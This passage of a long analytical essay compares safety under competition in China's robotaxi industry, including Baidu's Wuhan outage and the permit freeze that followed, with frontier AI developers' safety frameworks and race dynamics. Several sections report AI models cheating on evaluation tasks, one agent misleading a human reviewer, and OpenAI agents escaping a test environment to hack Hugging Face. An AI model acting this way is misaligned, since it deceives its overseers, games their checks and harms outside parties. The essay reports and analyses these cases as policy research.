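Foreign contracts bring higher fares, and local partners usually pay for the cars, as in Pony.ai's Manchester deal. WeRide's Middle East fleet grew from about 400 cars to about 600 between July and October. The company says it is Uber's largest partner outside the United States, counting only cars with no employee aboard. In Singapore, it works with the ride-hailing company Grab.

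WeRide aims to launch a commercial robotaxi service in Madrid by the end of 2026, with Uber finding the passengers and AVOMO running the fleet (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*). WeRide received its Spanish licence in September, when it was only starting to map the city, so it gave itself less than four months to prepare. It could meet that date safely by keeping employees in the cars, so the deadline will be a problem only if WeRide treats removing them as part of the launch.

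杨 (2026) reports in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that Pony.ai and Uber plan to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, and that Uber and other partners have committed to more than 4,000 cars in all. But Pony.ai's own stock exchange announcement describes those 4,000 as still under negotiation. 虎嗅网 points out that Pony.ai's rivals are expanding and courting the same partners, which leaves Pony.ai little time to prove that its partners will order again.

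Splitting the work this way could make robotaxis safer or less safe. A fleet operator that owns the cars and has a local reputation to protect may insist on caution, as PACCAR did with Aurora's trucks. But when one company writes the software, another maintains the cars and a third takes the bookings, a fault can arise that none of them takes responsibility for, as happened with the braking decision among teams at Uber.

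### What cities offer

In April 2024 Hubei Daily, a provincial government newspaper, reported that Wuhan had been the first Chinese city to adopt a policy for commercial driverless trials, and that it had done so to "seize" a new industry. By the end of 2023 the city had opened 3,379 kilometres of road to testing, in an area with 7.7 million people. Baidu made Wuhan the site of its largest driverless operation.

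Other cities followed, including Beijing, which has a demonstration zone in its southern suburb of Yizhuang where Baidu, Pony.ai and the state-owned carmaker BAIC work. According to Global Times, more than 1,500 vehicles, including delivery vans and street sweepers as well as robotaxis, have driven over 70 million kilometres there.

Shenzhen has been unusually open about why it drafted a revision of its testing rules. Its transport bureau wrote that cars with nobody inside had become a focus of technological competition between places, and that other cities were updating their policies quickly. It counted more than 710 driverless permits across China in 2024. It proposed to borrow from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, particularly on application procedures and the situations in which companies may test.

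A city that copies a rival's rules may copy its safeguards too, so competition among cities does not necessarily weaken safety standards. But a city that wants to attract the industry has a reason to approve cars quickly, and if a company's cars fail, officials elsewhere also have to deal with the public's reaction. The national government therefore has a reason to step in that no single city has.

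### The night of 31 March

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, some on main and elevated roads. Chinese media counted more than 100. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. Police said everyone got out safely and nobody was hurt, though ETNews, a Korean newspaper, mentions reports that other vehicles rear-ended stopped cars.

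Some passengers reached staff much more easily than others. One told the Chinese outlet Red Star News that the car drove jerkily from the start, then stopped after turning a corner. A message on the screen told passengers to stay inside with their seat belts on and said help would come in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, explained that there was a network fault, offered a refund and said it was fine to leave. According to the news site ifeng (凤凰网), another passenger pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Staff still had not arrived. Baidu's call centre was probably overwhelmed, as Waymo's remote staff were during the San Francisco power cut three months earlier.

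Nobody has published the cause. Police gave a preliminary finding of a "system fault", the customer service agent blamed the network, and the Chinese press later described a failure in Baidu's cloud servers. All three could be true. A hundred cars stopped on the same evening, so something they shared must have failed. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily, a Chinese business site, thought an unexpected event had triggered the cars' safety checks and that they stopped as designed.

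If so, the problem was that the cars were designed to stop when they lost contact with their servers. That is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but on an elevated road it exposes the passengers to traffic from behind, and a hundred cars stopping at once block traffic in the city and overwhelm the staff who are supposed to rescue them. Baidu would have needed a second way to reach its cars, or cars that could drive to the roadside without a connection. Backup sensors and brakes in each car would not have helped.

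Baidu also had some warning. In July 2024 several of its cars stopped in Wuhan and caused a traffic jam, and the next month a mapping fault interrupted the service. These incidents may have been unrelated to the later outage, but they showed that several cars could fail together.

### The reported freeze

Baidu stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. On 14 April the national ministries responsible for industry, policing and transport met to discuss self-driving tests. According to the official summary in *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026), they asked local authorities to assess themselves "in light of recent safety events", correct any problems they found, supervise testing from start to finish and prepare better for emergencies. Internet Info Agency (2026) adds that the ministries planned for national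 authorities, local authorities and the companies each to evaluate whether the technology was mature and safe.

These are instructions to officials and include no test that a car must pass. Neither summary includes a requirement for a backup connection, a maximum time for reaching stranded passengers or a limit on how many cars may depend on one server. The ministries may have set such requirements privately.

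The official summaries do not mention a freeze either. Bloomberg reported it on 29 April, in a story that The Star republished as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the authorities had stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or enter new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and the ministries did not answer questions from Bloomberg or Reuters. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9 percent that day, and Pony.ai's and WeRide's by about 2 percent.

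Existing services outside Wuhan continued. Pony.ai said it was operating normally in four cities and that its preparations in two more were on schedule. WeRide also reported normal service. The freeze stopped companies from growing but did not take their cars off the road, so it was much narrower than the suspension Baidu faced in Wuhan or the one Cruise had faced in California.

Public anger over jobs may have contributed to the 2026 freeze as much as safety concerns did. In 2024 Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work, and regulators froze approvals for several months to calm them. Bloomberg described the government in 2026 as weighing safety and fears about AI and jobs against its wish to compete with the United States. A visible outage can also alarm a government more than a series of unfilmed minor crashes, even if the outage injures no one.

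### Permits resume and Baidu returns

The review ended in late June. By 24 July some cities were issuing permits again, according to a second Bloomberg story, carried by The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which again cited unnamed people. One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, says the freeze lasted almost three months. The article adds that the new permits covered only testing and that each city still had to do its own safety evaluation. Companies could not yet use the permits to launch a commercial service without safety drivers.

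Shenzhen had meanwhile made it easier for robotaxi companies to enter its market. In June it said it would let companies test and demonstrate fully driverless vehicles on public roads, and it amended its rules to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis. The national review evidently did not stop cities from competing for the industry.

In early July, Wuhan residents began posting videos of Apollo Go cars, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August passengers could book rides in the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang districts. FintecDaily described a cautious return to suburban roads, away from the busy centre. In Caidian, some people waited a long time without getting a car. Starting on quieter roads with some safety drivers is a sensible way to test a repair, but neither Baidu nor the authorities published the conditions for the return. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised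 in April to publish its findings. By early September it had not done so, and Baidu had not explained what it had changed.

On 18 August, Baidu updated its passenger terms to say that the technology was still being tested and that it could not guarantee there would be no harm. The terms list network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks, which passengers accept by booking. This is more candid than what Baidu usually tells investors, but the terms protect the company and do not help a driver who runs into a stopped robotaxi.

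A week later China's legislature began considering a revised traffic law that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible when a car breaks traffic law while driving itself. A company that blamed something other than the self-driving system would have to prove it. The draft would also require self-driving cars to pass a test on following traffic rules. The liability rule would probably do more for safety than a three-month freeze, because companies would have to answer for each violation, even if no outage had drawn national attention.

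### Did competition cause the outage?

There is no evidence that Baidu skipped a safeguard in order to grow. It had rivals and was expanding quickly, but without a published cause for the fault, nobody can say whether it skipped a safeguard at all. A slower company might also have missed the fault.

Hello, a Chinese bike-sharing and ride-hailing company that came late to robotaxis, might be a stronger example of haste. It began trial rides in Zhuzhou in August 2025. In November one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision, and in December another trapped a pedestrian underneath it. Hello then suspended the service. Two serious incidents in the first five months fit the prediction that companies that are behind take more risk, but inexperience could also explain them, and there are no mileage figures to compare Hello's incident rate with other companies'.

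The same gap makes it impossible to rank the larger companies. Baidu had driven more than 240 million kilometres without a safety driver by mid-2026, over half of Waymo's total at the time. That would be plenty to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers if Baidu published its crashes in as much detail as Waymo. In its third-quarter results, as reported by 杨, Baidu instead claims an "excellent safety record", without mentioning Wuhan.

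Pony.ai's insurance premium is the best outside evidence about safety. It fell by 19 percent per car when the company renewed the policy for its newest robotaxis. But insurers may also cut prices to win a growing customer, and the premium for a policy that covers collisions would not reflect the disruption caused by robotaxis blocking a city's roads.

### Why rivals should care about one another's safety

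Baidu's competitors reportedly could not add any cars in China after Baidu's outage in Wuhan, whereas Waymo kept operating and growing after Cruise's crash in San Francisco. Each Chinese company therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful, but not necessarily a stronger reason to be careful itself.

Suppose five companies each have a 5 percent chance a year of causing a freeze. The chance that at least one does is

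1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226,

or about 23 percent. If one company halves its own risk, the figure falls only to about 21 percent. The careful company pays for all of its precautions and remains almost as likely to suffer a freeze.

A collective penalty can also help the company at fault relative to its rivals. Suppose an outage costs that company 100 million yuan and a rival earns 30 million from the passengers it loses, leaving the company 130 million behind. If a freeze costs the rival 30 million instead, the gap is only 70 million. The view that careless firms lose depends on careful firms gaining ground, and a freeze on everyone reduces that gain. Baidu still did worst in China because it alone lost its Wuhan service for four months.

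The companies could respond by sharing fault reports, or by asking for common rules on what a car should do when it loses its connection. In April Pony.ai and WeRide said safety was their top priority and they supported high standards, but their statements proposed no such measures. A freeze also protects established companies from newcomers. Pony.ai could keep running its existing cars, while Momenta had to wait for permission to test in Shenzhen.

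The freeze shows that a national government will hold back an industry it favours, even while competing with another country to lead it. But the companies could still grow elsewhere. Global Times' *World's first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026) reported on 23 July that Hong Kong, which has its own transport regulator, had given Apollo Go its first permit to test with nobody at the wheel. At the time, passengers in Wuhan still could not book a ride. Hong Kong limited the tests to Airport Island and had been trying out remote supervision since February, so it could draw on its own evidence. Lam's *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials* (2026) reported that the city had licensed only 63 self-driving vehicles by June, under seven pilot licences.

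Baidu's London trials began five days after the Hong Kong announcement, and WeRide announced its entry into Denmark on 3 August. Regulators in these places could set their own conditions, but they had no public account of what had gone wrong in Wuhan.

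## Do frontier AI developers face the same pressures?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason. No robotaxi company has so openly cited competition as a reason for weakening a safeguard. There is much less evidence that investors, public scores or lenient states have had the same effect on AI developers.

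### What the companies wrote about their rivals

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic (2026) replaced that approach on 24 February. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. One of its executives told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

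Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits this has not happened yet. It gave up the promise because it thought it might need the freedom later.

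Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its own researchers, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it had contained the risk of catastrophe or lost its lead, much as the leader in the race model can use its lead to work on safety. This promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is close. The second situation is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were as good, but a single competitor that couldn't make that case would release it from the promise. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

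OpenAI published its own competitor clause on 15 April 2025. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI could easily be more protective than a company with hardly any safeguards, and it would judge the overall risk itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause's critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

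Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether it can safely release a model that people might misuse. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

This argument is reasonable for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model provides it, so one company's safeguards stop few people if an equally good model has none. The argument is weak for AI systems that escape their developer's control, because each developer adds a separate danger. Google seems to recognise the difference, since it does not list other companies' models among the considerations for releasing a model that could speed up AI research or act against its users. It does, however, compare its security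 against theft with that of other developers.

The competitor clauses are documented, but they don't show that any company has used them to relax a safeguard. The evidence on Anthropic's withdrawn promise is stronger because the company gave the reason itself. The link between Waymo and Cruise's softer launch reviews depends on what employees remembered. But Cruise changed the checks it used to decide whether to expand, whereas Anthropic has not identified any model that it would have paused under the old rule.

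### Reports of shorter testing

The closest parallel to Cruise's launch reviews is OpenAI's safety testing, as the Financial Times described it in April 2025. People familiar with the testing told the newspaper that some testers had only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months previously. The newspaper linked this to competitive pressure.

OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's framework from the same month described automated tests as a way to keep up with rapid development cycles. Automation can save time without making a test worse, as simulation does for robotaxis. To find out whether it did so here, someone would have to run the old and new tests on the same model and compare the results. Unnamed people reported the shorter testing time, and without such a comparison,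 the claim that it made the models less safe is only an allegation.

OpenAI also disputes a more recent Financial Times report that in July 2026 it disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company says the team remains.

### Shareholders and revenue goals

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Its closing share price that day valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

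Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no control. According to Fortune's October account of the company's filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. On nearly everything else, one special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The seven founders jointly hold that share through a company, and they lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the company for 90 days.

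This gives Anthropic's managers more protection than TuSimple's had from investors who press for a launch date. The trust also has a part in safety decisions. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve its assessment of the risk. The trustees' position is a little like that of PACCAR, which had less to gain than Aurora from running trucks without a driver. But the founders' votes cannot stop shareholders from selling, and a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

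OpenAI's best-known revenue goal came from Sam Altman, its chief executive. In November 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI expected to end the year with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year and to reach "hundreds of billion" by 2030. He also put its spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Growing from $20 billion to $200 billion in five years requires

(200 / 20)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.58,

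or 58 percent growth every year. The commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue OpenAI had when Altman announced them.

As with Cruise's $50 billion target, a goal for 2030 can't explain what a company did in a particular month. But it does make delay expensive, because OpenAI owes much of the money for computers whether or not it has a new model to sell. The goal and the listing are documented, but it is only plausible that they affected any safety decision. An AI case comparable to TuSimple's driverless run would need a company to have dropped a test to meet a promised release date.

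### Benchmark scores

Developers usually announce a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The press and customers use these scores to rank companies. Companies choose what to submit, which is also a weakness of California's disengagement figures.

In April 2025, for example, Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation but released a different one, which ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its rules did not match what it expected from companies. Apple's change of definition in 2018 caused similar confusion, although Apple was still counting events from the same cars.

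AI models can also raise their own scores by cheating. The *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more involved cheating. A model that appeared to complete half of such tasks would therefore have honestly completed no more than 42 percent. In one case, an agent widened a confidence interval to make a cheated solution "look plausible" to a human reviewer.

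METR attributes the cheating to training that rewards results rather than honest work. If so, scores can do more harm in AI than they did in robotaxis. A manager could choose easier roads to improve miles per disengagement, but the car's software never learned to improve the figure itself. In training, an AI model learns whatever earns a high score, including how to fool the person checking it. Misleading scores are documented. Competition for a high ranking plausibly makes developers tolerate this kind of training, but this has not been shown.

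OpenAI now wants developers to limit their models using a common score, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Developers usually have an incentive to report good scores, but a developer close to the limit would have a reason to report a worse one, or to improve its model's skill at long tasks in ways that barely affect how well it predicts text.

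### State laws

States have not undercut one another on frontier AI the way Arizona undercut California on robotaxi testing. The table's details come from The Paypers' November 2026 article on New York's law and a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
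| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York and Illinois each required something that California had not. An AI developer also has less to gain from leaving a strict state than Uber did in 2016. It would have to give up its customers in California to avoid the state's law, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

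The laws resemble the Texas system in that the companies write the frameworks themselves. GovAI points out that the laws in California and New York built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. A state can punish a developer that breaks its own framework, but SB 53 lets the developer weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI published its document in May 2026 and said that its voluntary framework went beyond what the law required.

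Some federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws, as they have with robotaxis. A budget bill included a proposal to block state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. New York nevertheless opened developer registration under its AI law in autumn 2026. These attempts are documented, but a race among states to attract developers with weaker rules is so far only plausible.

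### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did rather than why OpenAI's managers had tested them in that way. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for wider investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs. Those investigations would explain the agents' conduct better than OpenAI's.

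California does blame the attack on haste. In its November lawsuit, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Attorney General Rob Bonta attributed it to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to stronger safeguards and the detailed reports OpenAI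 had published since.

Pusateri's reply does not settle whether OpenAI was in a hurry, because haste could have caused the same problem at all the labs. But the state has not proved its claim of a link to haste either. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks, which sounds more like Uber's failure to watch its drivers' recordings than like a decision to meet a deadline. A court could find OpenAI careless without learning anything about its schedule. The lawsuit may, however, bring out internal emails like those that made Uber's case easier to judge.

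### Pauses and the case for staying at the front

OpenAI has slowed down several times since the incident. On 7 August it said it would hold back its new model, Astra, until it had the right safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs of one kind were still on hold, but work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

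The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said, at the time of the August pause, that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI's pause counts against the claim, which Semafor attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that no company can slow down without help from regulators. But the pause was short, and it followed a public failure, when OpenAI had to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits. Waymo's suspensions of freeway driving followed the same pattern. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped, this time "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in overstating that cost, and it gave no figure for it.

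Anthropic defends its policy mainly by arguing that a careful developer has to stay near the front to do useful safety research and influence everyone else. The state laws provide some support for this, since legislators borrowed from frameworks that leading companies had written. But a company that wrongly thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. Similarly, Kyle Vogt's belief that his cars would save lives probably made expansion seem like the responsible choice at Cruise. Anthropic has promised to publish its reasoning when it relies on comparisons with rivals, which should help outsiders notice if it is wrong about being more careful, but only after it has decided to go ahead.

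Both companies say they would accept more restraint if others did too. In September Anthropic indicated that it might do more to help slow AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns so far were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended commercial competition as a source of progress and choice, but also asked all frontier developers to agree on limits so that a cautious company would not fall behind. This is more than Pony.ai and WeRide proposed after the Wuhan outage. As Constantin points out, however, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

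## Where robotaxis and frontier AI differ

When a robotaxi hits somebody, the police know where it happened, the company can take its cars off the road, and the crash rarely harms anyone beyond the scene. Some AI failures are similarly contained, but others could affect many people before anyone noticed. Because of differences like this, judging AI by the robotaxi record can overstate or understate its risks.

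### The kind of harm

The robotaxi record overstates the risk from everyday mistakes by frontier AI. Nobody has time to check a car's decision at 40 miles an hour, but a person can usually read a chatbot's answer or test its code before relying on it. AI developers also already earn billions from products that people supervise, so they have less reason than robotaxi companies to remove human supervision early. This advantage shrinks as customers let AI agents work alone.

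The robotaxi record is too reassuring a guide to the worst AI failures. Even the Wuhan outage stayed within one city. If an AI model helped somebody make a dangerous virus, the harm might appear months later and continue after the developer had switched the model off. A developer also cannot recall a model whose files people have already downloaded.

### Permits and measurement

A robotaxi company usually needs a state's permission to carry passengers, although in Texas getting permission takes little more than a form and a signed statement. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists the lack of approval rules as one reason AI companies face less restraint than drug companies.

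A permit is useful mainly because a regulator can take it away. California suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the San Francisco crash. OpenAI needed no permit, and California sued it four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A court still has to decide the case. The robotaxi record is therefore too reassuring as a guide to frontier AI, except for Uber's testing in Arizona, which also required no permit.

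Robotaxi companies also have a natural measure of safety, injuries per mile, and human drivers to compare it with. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that driverless crash data are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers, which complicates the comparison. AI has no equivalent of a mile, however. A developer could count harmful answers per million conversations, but conversations about toxins are more dangerous than conversations about recipes, and the mix of topics changes as the customers do. Some AI models have also learned to mislead the people checking their work.

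No human baseline exists for a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator wanted 95 percent confidence that each developer had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing one. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, that would take

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

developer-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years for ten developers. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, and developers replace them every few months. Waymo could at least show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. An AI developer cannot show anything comparable about the risks that worry people most.

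### Liability

After a robotaxi crash, investigators have one car, one company and usually a recording. Someone harmed through an AI model may have to show that a particular answer contributed to the harm, when the user and the company that built a product on the model also played a part. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that developers disclose little about how they test their models and manage risks, so it is hard for outsiders to establish what a developer should have done.

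But when millions of people use the same model, many may have the same complaint, and together they can sue for far more than one injured pedestrian could. For harms that many users share, liability might therefore restrain AI developers more than it has restrained robotaxi companies.

An AI developer could not pay for the largest harms it might cause. Cruise paid roughly $10 million to the woman its car dragged. At that rate, compensating 175,000 injured people would take all of the $1.75 trillion that Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual and police one another through it. A mutual is an insurance company owned by its policyholders, so each developer would lose money when another was careless. A mutual could not pay for a catastrophe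 either, but it might notice a careless member before a catastrophe happened.

### How fast the product spreads

Waymo needed years to build up a fleet of 4,488 cars, while an AI developer can give a new model to all its customers on the same day. A fault that does serious harm once in a million uses would do so about once every two weeks at Waymo's half a million rides a week. In a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day, the same fault would do serious harm 100 times on the first day.

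The chatbot's developer would also find out sooner and could correct the fault for everyone at once. Rapid spread is therefore worst when harm is delayed or hard to see, because more people are harmed before anyone looks for the cause. Robotaxi software also spreads all at once, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. A single Waymo update in September 2025 put the school-bus fault in about 3,000 cars.

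### Use inside the company

An AI model becomes valuable as soon as the developer's own staff can use it to write code or do research, possibly months before any customer sees it. A robotaxi is of little use to its owner while it sits in the depot, and test cars drive on public streets, where police and neighbours can see them. Robotaxis can also kill people outside the company before launch, as happened when a test car struck Elaine Herzberg.

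OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. A law that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late to prevent that. Robotaxi regulation is a poor guide for preventing such incidents because it concentrates on what companies do in public.

### One winner, and AI that helps build AI

Robotaxi companies compete city by city, and several can survive. Another anonymous expert in the survey had seen this behaviour in the car and chemical industries and expected that "the same pressures will apply more strongly here given the winner-take-all dynamics". So far several AI developers sell competing models, but a race can be fierce because managers expect a single winner, even if they turn out to be wrong.

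In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much the prize matters. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. Speeding up improves a company's chance of winning the market but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all the companies. Each company counts only its own share of that loss.

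In Gan's main case, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Removing the contest for the market before the other cause closes more than 90 percent of that gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. Its share is 44 percent in a milder case, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

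These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. The paper therefore calculates how strong competition would have to be to produce that speed, rather than measuring how strong it is.

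Robotaxis improve with experience, but slowly. Even with 271 million miles of experience, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. Gan assumes that better AI models help build their successors, so that by the end of the takeoff period the same computing power produces research ten times as fast. Under that assumption, companies going at full speed need about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months.

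Regulators have not worked that fast on robotaxis. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo's school-bus fix about 14 months after the fault first appeared, and China's freeze alone lasted almost three months. If AI research does speed up like this, governments will have far less time to respond than they have had with robotaxis.

| Difference | Robotaxis | Frontier AI | Robotaxi record as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
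| Everyday mistakes | Can kill at once | People can often check first | Too alarming |
| Worst harm | Local and visible | Possibly delayed, widespread and irreversible | Too reassuring |
| Permission | Usually needed, and states can withdraw it | Not needed under the main state laws | Too reassuring |
| Measurement | Injuries per mile, compared with human drivers | No common unit, and no baseline for a catastrophe | Too reassuring |
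| Liability | One crash, one company | Disputed causes, many victims | Too alarming for common harms, too reassuring for the largest |
| Spread | Cars one at a time, software at once | All customers at once | Too reassuring if the harm is hard to see |
| Use before release | Tests on public roads | Valuable inside the company, out of sight | Too reassuring |
| Market | Many cities, several survivors | Possibly one winner | Too reassuring if developers expect one winner |
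| Effect of early success | Somewhat better software | AI may speed up AI research | Too reassuring if research accelerates |

### When an accident is too large to learn from

The view that careless firms lose depends on accidents being small enough for everyone else to survive. Uber's crash killed one person and Cruise's injured one, so regulators, rivals and the public were still there to punish each company and learn from the crash. After a large enough AI catastrophe, a penalty would be useless, and the threat of one deters managers beforehand only if they expect someone to be able to impose it.

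Smaller accidents may come first. The attack on Hugging Face was one, and OpenAI did slow down after it. How much protection such warnings give depends on how many of them an industry needs before it changes. Suppose one serious AI failure in ten is catastrophic. The first will probably be survivable, with a chance of 90 percent. But the chance that the first five all are is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so an industry that needed five scares would have a 41 percent chance of a catastrophe along the way. One scare was not enough for the robotaxi industry, since Cruise's crash followed Uber's.

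An AI developer would have to face consequences for near misses, such as a model that escapes from a test and harms nobody. Regulators have sometimes imposed them on robotaxi companies. California banned Waymo from its freeways over closed-lane incidents in which nobody was hurt. The state could do this because the cars were on public roads and it already had the power to restrict them.

### What it would take to freeze AI

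China could freeze its robotaxi industry because every new car needed a permit and anyone could see the cars. AI would be easier to freeze in one respect, since only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. But a ban on new releases would not stop a company from using a new model internally. To prevent that, a government would have to control training or the computing power used for it.

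The greater obstacle is rivalry between countries. A three-month pause in robotaxi permits did not threaten China's security. President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). A government that believes this will not stop its own companies unless it can verify that others have stopped too.

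A week later, five leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the signatories accept four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. If every company used a quarter of its computing power for safety work, however, the chance of catastrophe in the main case would fall from 75 to about 54 percent.

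Gan's equations also give an idea of how strict a common limit would have to be. If x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

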